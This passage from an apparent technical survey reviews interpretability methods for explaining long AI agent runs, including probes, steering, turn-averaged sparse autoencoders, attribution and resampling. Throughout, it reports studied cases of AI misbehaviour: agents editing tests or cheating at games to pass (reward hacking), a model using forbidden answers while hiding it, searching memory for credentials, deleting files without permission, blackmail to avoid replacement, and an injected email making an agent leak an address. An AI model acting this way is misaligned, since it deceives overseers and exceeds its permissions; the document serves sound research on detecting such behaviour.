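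To test whether the probe's direction had a causal role, they used steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs. At the end of the prompt, steering towards valid actions fixed up to 41.5% of hallucinations and broke 10.8% of valid actions. Steering a little later, as the model began to specify the page element, fixed 85.4% and broke 7.0%. At those later rates, steering all the agent's actions would reduce the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 9.5%. Doubling the steering strength fixed no hallucinations and broke nearly every valid action.

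The direction's effectiveness also depended on formatting. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, a structured data format, steering fixed 58.1% of hallucinations. The published percentages are consistent with 18 of 31 failures fixed, compared with 35 of 41 in the original format. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the samples are small. An investigator should still recheck a probe or steering direction whenever the agent's tools change how they present information.

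**Sparse autoencoder features.** Aghzal and colleagues also applied an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, 64 of them active per token. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suggest that autoencoders trained on ordinary text may lack features for things like pursuing a goal or choosing a tool.

This was a weak test because it covered only one dictionary, at the model's last layer, whereas the best steering results came from layers 17 and 18 of 28. Training data can also make a large difference. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows that a dictionary trained on chat conversations represented the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request with fewer and more interpretable features than one trained on general text. A dictionary trained on agent runs might do better here, and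 Aghzal and colleagues recommend building one.

The case study covers one small model on one kind of task, as its authors acknowledge. It is also a limited test of their argument about long runs, because the agent took at most ten steps and could see at most three earlier ones, and no experiment traced a hallucination back to a decision at an earlier step. The problems with locating causes and constructing baselines therefore appeared even in short runs. Longer histories would probably make both problems worse, but the case study did not measure by how much.

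### Objections the authors answer

Aghzal and colleagues doubt that applying existing causal methods to agents more carefully will yield complete explanations that people can act on, though they agree that it can produce partial insights, as their own work did. When many components share responsibility, testing them one by one quickly becomes impractical. They propose using behavioural and correlational methods to find promising candidates and reserving causal tests for those.

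Another objection is that studying behaviour is enough. Defenders of circuit analysis reply that behavioural tests show that an agent fails and when, but not which computation caused the failure. Such tests can also miss rare failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could monitor that mechanism and intervene before the agent acts. The case study gives some support for monitoring, because its probe gave a warning before the model wrote anything. But nobody needed to understand the mechanism for the probe to work, so the result is little evidence that a full circuit is necessary. Whether finding one is worth the effort depends on the question an investigator needs to answer.

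Aghzal and colleagues expect better training to reduce agent failures, but they warn that training without understanding the mechanisms can cause hidden damage. They cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations. They also think that knowing which components are responsible for a failure could make training more precise. This is a good reason to study mechanisms before training the next model, though it doesn't help someone explain a run that has already happened.

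### A compact state behind the decision to call a tool

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) had more success with a narrower decision, whether to call a tool or answer in ordinary text. In the study's main model, Qwen3-8B, the first token of the response shows which the model chose, because every tool call opens with the same special marker.

To get a baseline for comparison, one study used pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. The model calls the tool for writing files when asked to "write" a function, but answers in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The study kept only pairs that produced this contrast, using 300 for analysis and 200 for testing.

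Activation patching showed that the decision passes through the activation at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. Copying that one activation from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner produced a tool call in every test pair. The researchers then averaged the difference over the 300 pairs:

tool-call vector = average of [ h("write" prompt) − h("discuss" prompt) ]

Here h is the activation at that layer and position, and "write" and "discuss" stand for two groups of five verbs. Adding the vector made the model call the tool on all the test prompts where it had answered in text, and subtracting it stopped all the calls on the other test prompts.

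The scores were perfect partly because the pairs were chosen to be clear-cut. A harder test used customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to simulated users. For Qwen3-8B, these contexts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and included 16 to 43 available tools. The researchers applied the vector, without refitting it, at about 200 points where the model was about to call a tool and 200 where it was about to reply in text. They did the same with six other models, each with its own vector.

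| Model | Tool calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors of the same size never caused a call and stopped at most 17.3% of calls in any model. The tool-call vector therefore captures something the models use in real conversations, although its effect is uneven.

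Gong and colleagues also examined how the state arises. The instructions on how to format a tool call create a strong tendency to make one, and verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress that tendency. Removing the contributions of five suppressing features, out of about 655,000 features in the relevant layers, raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a call from 3.0% to 25.5%. The available tools also affect how the model treats a verb. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the only tool wrote files, and in all cases when the only tool submitted reviews.

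These results bear mainly on localizability, which they partly support. A single activation can control the decision, but the computation that produces and uses it is spread widely through the model. In a circuit search, the 5,000 most important connections recovered only 4% of the difference between calling and not calling, and 100,000 connections recovered 81%. Aghzal and colleagues found a similar contrast in their web agent, where steering along one direction fixed most hallucinations but changing selected components fixed few.

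The study also weakens the claim about baselines, because Gong and colleagues found the vector in artificial pairs and then used it in long conversations that had no matched partner. But they measured only the next token, not what the agent did afterwards, so their experiments do not test the closed-system assumption.

Deciding whether to call a tool is also simpler than most choices an investigator has to explain. In the invoicing run, editing the test and repairing the tax calculation both required a tool call, so the tool-call vector could not explain why the agent chose the test. The method behind the vector might still help. An investigator could change one item in the context at a time, such as the expected total or a comment in the tax file, and keep the changes that make the agent edit the tax file instead. Comparing the model's activations with and without those changes might reveal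 a state that controls the choice.

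## Summarising the model's internal state turn by turn

An investigator can compare activations at one step only after choosing the step, and choosing it requires a record of the whole run that a person can scan. Suppose a run has a million tokens in 2,000 turns, and a sparse autoencoder activates 50 features per token (L0 = 50):

1,000,000 tokens × 50 features = 50 million readings

Computing and storing these is affordable, but nobody can read them. A summary with 50 features per turn is far shorter:

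2,000 turns × 50 features = 100,000 readings

If half the turns are the agent's, showing only the five strongest features for each agent turn leaves 5,000 labels, which a person can skim in an afternoon.

### Pooling the readings for each token

The simplest method is to keep the ordinary SAE and reduce each feature's activations within a turn to one number, usually the maximum, the mean or the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The table shows these values for three invented features in a 500-token turn of the invoicing run.

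| Feature and its readings | Maximum | Mean | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Looking for a shortcut": strength 9 on 4 tokens | 9 | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| "Python code": strength 3 on 400 tokens | 3 | 2.4 | 80% |
| "Mild doubt": strength 0.5 on 300 tokens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% |

Only the maximum ranks the shortcut first. But it doesn't show how long a feature lasted, so one stray reading can look like a major event, and stray readings are more likely in a long turn. The mean nearly erases the shortcut, and it can't distinguish a strong reading on a few tokens from a faint one on hundreds. The share of active tokens doesn't measure strength, and it ranks features for formatting and programming language highly. Storing the maximum, its position and the mean takes little space and avoids the worst of these problems.

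### Averaging before looking for features

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reverse the order. They average the residual stream over a turn and then train a dictionary on the averages. For a turn T with |T| tokens, the average is

x̄ = (1 / |T|) × (sum of x_t over all tokens t in T)

The average of a turn's activations has the same dimension as a single activation, so the SAE needs no redesign. It produces L0 features per turn, however long the turn is.

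Much of a token's activation represents the particular word and what is likely to come next. These details vary from token to token and largely cancel out in the average, while the topic and tone remain. An ordinary SAE reconstructs these averages poorly because they are unlike anything in its training data. Its reconstruction error on them was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for a dictionary trained on averages.

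The main experiments used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 128 active per turn. One pass through the training data covered 1.58 million turns and took about an hour and a half on four H100 processors.

In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, whereas the turn-averaged dictionary had a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues picked the example for this contrast, but they also compared the dictionaries on 2,000 turns held out from training.

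In a discrimination test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick which of ten turns matched a list of feature descriptions. It chose correctly 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with ordinary features pooled by their maximum. In a coverage test, it read a structured summary of a turn and judged which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list to the maximum-pooled one in 79.7% of cases. In a shorter account of the same work in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reported a 77% preference for turn-averaged features over per-token features. Ordinary features often name a distinctive word, which identifies a turn but describes little of its other content.

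The coverage result depends on how the judge is set up. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to keep the format consistent, Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged features fell to 50.6%, no better than chance. Three other combinations of judge and prompt gave between 67.8% and 84.4%. A measure based on the similarity of text descriptions also ranked turn-averaged features first, at 0.663, but ordinary features pooled by summing scored almost as high, at 0.647. An investigator who has only an ordinary SAE can therefore get part of the benefit by summing its features.

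Agent turns can be far longer than chat messages, since one tool result may contain an entire log file. Der and colleagues say that the improvement carries over to turns 150 times longer than the training average. Their evidence is two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, chosen from around 50. The turn-averaged features picked up macroeconomics in a financial report and computer graphics in a paper on rendering grass, which the ordinary features missed. But each document has a fairly uniform subject, so the evidence doesn't cover long turns in which an agent reverses an earlier decision.

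A dictionary trained only on the assistant's turns reconstructed users' turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than the assistant's. Training on both cut the error on users' turns by more than half. Tool results differ from both, so a dictionary for agent runs should probably be trained on them as well.

### What the average loses

Averaging activations has the same weakness as taking the mean of a feature's readings. A brief thought barely changes the average, and a dictionary that keeps only the strongest features will probably drop it. In the invoicing run, the thought that changing the expected total would be quicker might take up eight tokens before a long block of code. The summary would describe a turn about editing Python, and the investigator could miss the step that explains the run.

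Averaging over shorter spans reduces this problem. The method works on any stretch of text, so an investigator can average the agent's reasoning separately from its tool calls, or average each paragraph on its own. This produces more readings, but still far fewer than one set per token. A plain average still counts every token in the span equally, although models sometimes concentrate information about a sentence at its full stop.

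Der and colleagues also trained a nested dictionary, in which half the features learn to rebuild the turn's average while the full set rebuilds each token. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary SAE on single tokens, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162, so one dictionary could be used both to scan turns and to inspect tokens. But when they pooled its readings by summing, the coverage judge preferred it in only 31.5% of comparisons on average, against 87.9% for the turn-averaged dictionary.

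### Attribution graphs with turns as units

Turn-averaged features also make attribution graphs smaller, because each node stands for one feature in one turn at one layer. With four layers and 50 features, the million-token run would have 400,000 candidate nodes instead of 200 million. The researchers compute edge weights much as in a standard graph, but average each effect over the tokens in the two turns the edge connects.

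To check these weights, Der and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the target. They tested the 40 strongest edges in each of 300 conversations. The graphs almost always predicted whether the target would rise or fall. They predicted the size of the change less well, and turn-averaged features did worse at this than ordinary ones. Agreement between the predicted and measured changes also weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six, so the graphs may be less reliable for agent runs with hundreds of turns.

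One practical use would be to find which instruction influenced an answer. The researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Each time, the targeted paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For instance, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0% when the user asked for a multiplication. These increases were too small to notice without the neutral question for comparison. Ordinary features gave nearly the same results, so the only advantage of averaging here was a smaller graph.

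In a longer example, a 14-turn conversation, a model refused a user's requests, then complied, then wrote repetitive nonsense. Pruning cut the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these, the researchers assembled by hand a chain that led from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text. With ordinary features, the same search led to chemical names and JSON. The turn-level account is easier to understand, but it is a single case built by hand.

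### States that last longer than a token

Averaging over turns deals with one consequence of a deeper problem. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard SAEs rest on a false assumption about text. The training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the features z at different tokens are statistically independent:

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

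In the models studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The activations also became more complex further into a text, but a standard SAE is designed as if about the same number of features were enough everywhere. As a result, it may represent one lasting state with different features from one token to the next. In a record of an agent run, this could look like a change of plan when only the wording had changed.

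Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

x_t = predictable part + novel part

A learned attention step builds the predictable part of each activation from earlier tokens, and a sparse dictionary describes the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this method reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs.

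Lubana and colleagues also used 50 artificial stories with known boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAE features tended to group repeated words instead, such as every "and". An investigator might use the predictable part to divide a run into episodes, such as reading the code or trying fixes, even where these don't coincide with turns. They tested the method on stories, dialogue and ambiguous sentences, but not on agents. The predictable part may also be harder to label than a short list of features, because the method doesn't require it to be sparse.

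*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sparse dictionary but trains some of its features to activate with similar strength on neighbouring tokens. Der and colleagues object that features for broad concepts often appear at scattered positions instead of changing smoothly. The dictionary from Der's group avoids this problem within a turn, but its training still treats each turn as unrelated to the next.

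### Comparing feature summaries with written ones

A simpler method is to have a language model summarise the run's transcript. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries with SAE features for agents learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Two training runs of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 6,400 game records, each about 50,000 tokens long. The part they analysed came to 114 gigabytes, with about 6 billion feature readings.

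The researchers extracted the features by passing the agent's text through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and using a dictionary trained on that model. The features show how Gemma represents the text, so they can't reveal a consideration that influenced the agent, Qwen3, but left no trace in its words. But the approach works on transcripts from any agent, including one whose internals the investigator can't access.

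The feature-based method pooled every feature over the agent's own text in each game in four ways (active or not, maximum, mean and sum), then looked for features that changed during training. A language model labelled these features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest into hypotheses about behaviour. For example, four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles became the hypothesis that the agent was increasingly playing an emperor. The competing method condensed each game into about 10,000 tokens, combined those summaries for each stage of training, and used a model to identify what had changed.

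To test each hypothesis, the researchers showed other language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 hypotheses from grouped features, 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from summaries. This test favours features because a short excerpt can show a habit of speech but rarely a long strategy. Three Diplomacy experts instead rated the summaries' hypotheses most helpful, at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for grouped features and 0.63 for single features.

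People also found the hypotheses harder to use than the models did. In a second study with 32 volunteers, telling them that the agent divided the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, but telling them that it switched into foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign words. Readers therefore need to see the passages where a feature was active as well as its label.

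The features revealed two unexpected habits. The agent had learned to send duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward under the game's scoring, and had begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing. Yan and colleagues confirmed both habits by searching the text. For a single long run, this suggests using a written summary to follow the main events and grouped features to find small, repeated behaviours that the summary leaves out.

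### Probe scores over the course of a run

If the investigator already suspects something specific, a probe can follow it through the run with one number per token:

score at token t = σ(w · x_t + b)

Here w is the direction the probe detects, b is an offset, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The investigator can plot the score over the run and look for the turns where it rises.

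Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction by taking simple artificial coding examples and subtracting the average activation without hacking from the average with it. The passages that most strongly activated this direction included one about designing computers to do well on speed tests and one about a map-making program that cheated by hiding information in its images. This suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general. It also means that a probe's score might rise when an agent only reads about cheating.

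According to Goodfire, the probes caught hacking that another model missed when monitoring the chain of thought, and they worked well on data unlike their training examples. The probes also add little compute because they use activations the agent already computes, whereas a second model has to read the whole transcript. Across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks, Goodfire found hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, counting cases where the agent copied a remembered solution when instructed to solve the problem. When most runs contain some hacking, knowing where in the run the probe's score rises is more useful than a single verdict on the whole run.

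A probe's threshold matters more as runs get longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its probe's threshold so that 5% of harmless examples exceed it. At that rate, 1,000 harmless agent turns would produce about 50 false alarms. An investigator could inspect the highest-scoring turns first instead of relying on a threshold.

The training labels also determine what a probe detects. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* combines SAE features with simple classifiers to estimate hacking at every token. *hacktrace* (2026) points out that the labels in earlier work of this kind recorded whether a hacking or a control version of the model had written the text. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to recognise the hacking version and give high scores even to passages where that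 version did nothing wrong.

Sometimes a probe is unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter model in which simple checks of the output detected hacks as well as probes did. In the invoicing run, comparing the files from before and after the run would show that the agent had edited the test.

### Following features through Claude Mythos Preview's sessions

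Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features to screen real agent transcripts during training. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the maximum activation of features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged any transcript with a maximum in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups. One transcript stood out because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria.

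Anthropic also followed features step by step through individual sessions. In one, an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer anyway and used it without saying so.

| What the model did | Features active at that point |
|---|---|
| Wrote a search query that was too broad | None of concern |
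| Saw the answer in the results | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Reasoned that this had been unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Widened its confidence interval so that the answer would look less suspicious | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

Anthropic concludes that the original query was probably an accident. The cheating features appeared only after the query, which supports this conclusion. However, a missing feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because the dictionary covers only one layer and may lack the relevant concept. A single maximum for the whole transcript would have shown that the cheating features were active, but not when they appeared.

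In another session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and began searching a running program's memory for them. A feature for security risks appeared when the model first inspected the program and grew stronger during the memory search. A feature for persisting after failure appeared after each error. Anthropic reads this as awareness that the actions might be unsafe, but says the features gave no clear evidence that the model knew the actions were wrong.

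In steering experiments on this session, weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model work by ordinary means instead of looking for credentials. Strengthening the feature also reduced the credential search, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The same feature can therefore accompany a risky action or help prevent one, so its strength in a turn doesn't measure how inclined the model was to take a risky action.

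Anthropic got a more consistent result by comparing many turns just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, with similar transcripts where the model stopped to think instead. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and directions for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering it towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

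## Finding the steps that decided the run

A turn-by-turn summary shows where the model's internal state changed, but some of those changes do not affect how the run ends. To test whether a step mattered, an investigator can use resampling, which means restarting the agent from the same point many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. Restarts from the same point can continue differently because language models generate tokens partly at random.

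### Measuring the effect of a step

The effect of step k on an outcome is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of step k = P(outcome | history including step k) − P(outcome | history before step k)

A decision point is a step where this difference is large. Suppose that in the invoicing run the agent reads the tax file and then writes that the expected total looks out of date. The investigator restarts the agent 50 times from just before that remark, and it edits the test 10 times (20%). In 50 restarts from just after the remark, it edits the test 35 times (70%). The standard error of the difference is

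√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.086

so the effect is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 67. Fifty restarts are too few for smaller effects. A rise from 40% to 50% would have an interval from −9 to 29 points. And if someone tests 500 steps that do nothing, about 25 will pass a 5% significance test by chance, so it is worth measuring promising steps again with fresh samples.

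The simple difference can also understate the importance of a choice that the model nearly always makes the same way. Suppose the agent writes the remark in 90% of restarts, edits the test in 70% of those, and never edits it without the remark. The probability of an edit is already 63% before the remark, so the measured effect is only 7 points. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the original sentence only with replacements that have a different meaning, which here would give the full 70 points. For outcomes with more than two possibilities, it uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

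### Candidates from the existing record

Restarting an agent at every step takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to look for candidate steps in the data already collected. The investigator can list the turns where the average features changed most or where a probe's score jumped. *REVEAL* (2026) similarly uses run outcomes and local patterns in the activations to select events for further study.

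This takes no new runs, but it produces false alarms because the features also change when the agent merely opens a file on another subject. A jump in the features may also mean that the agent received information rather than made a choice, as when the forbidden answer appeared in Claude Mythos Preview's search results.

### Tracing an action back through the history

When the investigator already knows which action needs explaining, they can ask which earlier parts of the run made it more likely. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide the history into components, such as a user's message, a tool result or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They reveal these to the model one at a time and calculate

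ψᵢ = log P(action | components 1 to i)

gainᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

If ψ rises from −6 to −2 when the tax file appears, the gain is 4, and editing the test has become about 55 (e⁴) times more likely. This takes far less compute than resampling because the model only scores an action it has already taken instead of generating new ones. It requires access to the model's probabilities.

Within the components that score highest, Qian and colleagues rank each sentence by the sum of two numbers:

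drop = log P(action | history up to this component) − log P(action | same history without the sentence)

hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | history up to this component)

They tried the method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice and said it had helped earn $800. In another run, an agent leaked a user's address after reading an email containing hidden instructions. The method picked out the email and then the sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

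Five people marked the sentences they thought had caused each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting one sentence at a time. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who could easily overlook an unexpected cause.

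The order of messages in the history affects their scores. If two messages influence the action only in combination, the later one gets all the credit. A statement such as "I will update the test", written just before the edit, will probably score highly without explaining where the intention came from. The investigator can then apply the method to that statement.

### Interrupting the run with a question

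An investigator can also copy the run at a given turn, add a question such as "Which file will you change?", and record the answer. Each answer takes only a few tokens, so the investigator can do this at every turn and look for the turn where the answers change.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a version of this on mathematical reasoning by stopping the model after each sentence and making it give a final answer, 100 times per sentence. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it decided in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Forced answers missed that sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation. They could similarly miss the importance of an agent's decision to open a particular file, because the agent can't yet report what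 it will do with the contents.

### Resampling written reasoning

Letting the model continue to the end did reveal the effect of sentence 13. For this part of the study, Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations per sentence, or about 14,400 per solution. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had larger effects than those that did calculations.

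The study also looked for signs of a sentence's importance inside the model that take less compute to measure than resampling. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and those sentences tended to have larger effects on later ones, but the correlation was only 0.22. Blocking all attention to a sentence gave results that correlated with resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. These measures could help decide where to resample, but they are too weak to replace resampling.

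Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model expresses the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again whenever similar content returns. They call the number of rounds needed to remove it the sentence's resilience, and measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. The ordinary measure gave every type of sentence roughly the same importance. On the stricter measure, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored noticeably higher than the others, while statements about self-preservation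 had almost no effect (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). The self-preservation statements also disappeared after one to four rounds.

This is good evidence that writing such statements did not drive the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a concern for self-preservation could influence the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is one reason to examine activations after resampling has identified the important sentences.

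### Resampling agents that use tools

*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to agents by treating each tool call and its result as one unit. The agents played a large version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent and could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. For four runs of OpenAI's o3, two with cheating and two with hints, the researchers restarted the agent 20 times before and after each action.

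The critical choice came early, when o3 either tried to read the opponent's source code or went straight to a practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and gave the model no information about the opponent. The researchers could not explain why. The same analysis of GPT-5 found no clear pattern. With 20 restarts on each side, a change has to exceed roughly 30 points to stand out from noise, so the researchers could have missed smaller effects. The two-week project cost about $3,000, almost all of it for access to the models.

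*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores the environment as well as the conversation. Its agents work in a simulated retailer's back office, issuing refunds and correcting stock records. The researchers return a failed run to its exact state before a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue from there five times. They also run five continuations with the original action as a placebo.

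In the placebo condition, agents restarted from a random step with their original action. Across 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, these restarts succeeded 27.7% of the time. A success after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused it.

A run may also have no single decisive step. In one failed run, the agent sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Replacing that email led to success in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the placebo, which suggests that the best place to repair a run may come well after the original cause.

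### Changing the evidence

Resampling compares only choices the model might actually make. If the agent writes the same thing at a step every time, the probabilities before and after are identical, so the measured effect is zero. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that such a zero means the effect was not measured, and does not show that the step had no influence.

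When an agent always makes the same choice, an investigator can look for the cause by changing what the agent read beforehand. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies search agents that receive ten documents at a time. It deletes the documents at each step one at a time, replaying the run from that step after each deletion. How useful a document looked on its own did not predict how much it contributed to the run. In the invoicing example, the investigator could delete a comment in the tax file that warns against changes and see whether the agent still edits the test. The comment must stay deleted if the agent opens the file again, or the agent may react to the inconsistency.

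Edits to the model's own reasoning need more care. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other contexts changed the outcome little. When they sampled many sentences from the model at that point and kept one with the intended meaning, the insertion had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Right after the insertion, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario, compared with 11.4% of its own. A thought may therefore still be important even if a handwritten version of it fails to change the agent's behaviour.

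An edit can also reveal too much to the agent. Canale and Soulis discard free-text fields such as "reason" from replacement actions, so that whoever proposes a repair can't use those fields to instruct the agent.

### When the environment can't be rewound

Dreadnode, an AI security company, distinguishes two kinds of replay in its software documentation. The simpler kind sends the model the same input again and records its next action without carrying it out. This is safe, and it is enough when the outcome of interest is the next action, such as which file the agent edits. The other kind resets the files to their earlier state and then actually runs the tools.

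Copying an environment is practical when it consists of files or a simulation, but no one can take back an email or return a live website to last week's state. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saves the environment at 1,036 points and tries each permitted type of action from there, producing 3,115 outcomes. That is about three per point, which is useful for training a model across many situations but too few to measure any one of them.

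A language model could also simulate tool results. An investigator using such a simulator should use it for restarts both before and after the step, and should first check that the agent behaves much as it did with the recorded results. Otherwise, a measured effect may come more from the simulator than from the agent.

Developers also need to be able to restore the conversation. Context compaction can make the full transcript differ from what the model received, so they need to save the exact input for each turn. Hosted models can still respond differently to identical inputs, even with randomness turned off. Shah's software reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

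### Causes that come long before their effects

Restarting a run at an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later one, which creates a problem if the investigator compares the restarts with the original run. Mahale illustrates this with a four-step example. Step 2 retrieves a piece of information that is equally likely to be good or bad, and step 4 acts on it correctly 90% of the time. Each contributes half of the final score, while steps 1 and 3 do nothing. In the original run everything went well and the score was 1. The last column applies the before-and-after definition to the same example.

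| Step | Average score after a restart, minus the original score | Effect by the before-and-after definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieves the information) | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (acts on the information) | −0.05 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, step 1 looks as important as step 2 because restarting from step 1 also reruns step 2. The before-and-after definition avoids this because both sets of restarts rerun all the later steps.

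Shah compares against the original run and addresses the problem by choosing the latest step that still has a clear effect, called the point of commitment. In Mahale's simulations, this rule selected step 4 all 60 times, whereas a measure of each step's own contribution selected step 2 52 times. The point of commitment is the last chance to prevent an outcome, but someone who wants to know why an agent acted usually needs the earlier step that changed the outcome.

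Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, so correcting either one would have prevented the failure, and each appears fully responsible when tested alone. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many combinations of other steps. In a test with two equally necessary mistakes, the mistakes received 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total of 0.91. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method is feasible only for a short list of candidate steps or with a limited sample of combinations.

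### Decisions that build up gradually

Sometimes no single step decides the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint, ran the model 100 times, and repeated this with one more sentence each time. The probability of the wrong answer usually rose gradually over the whole chain. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint.

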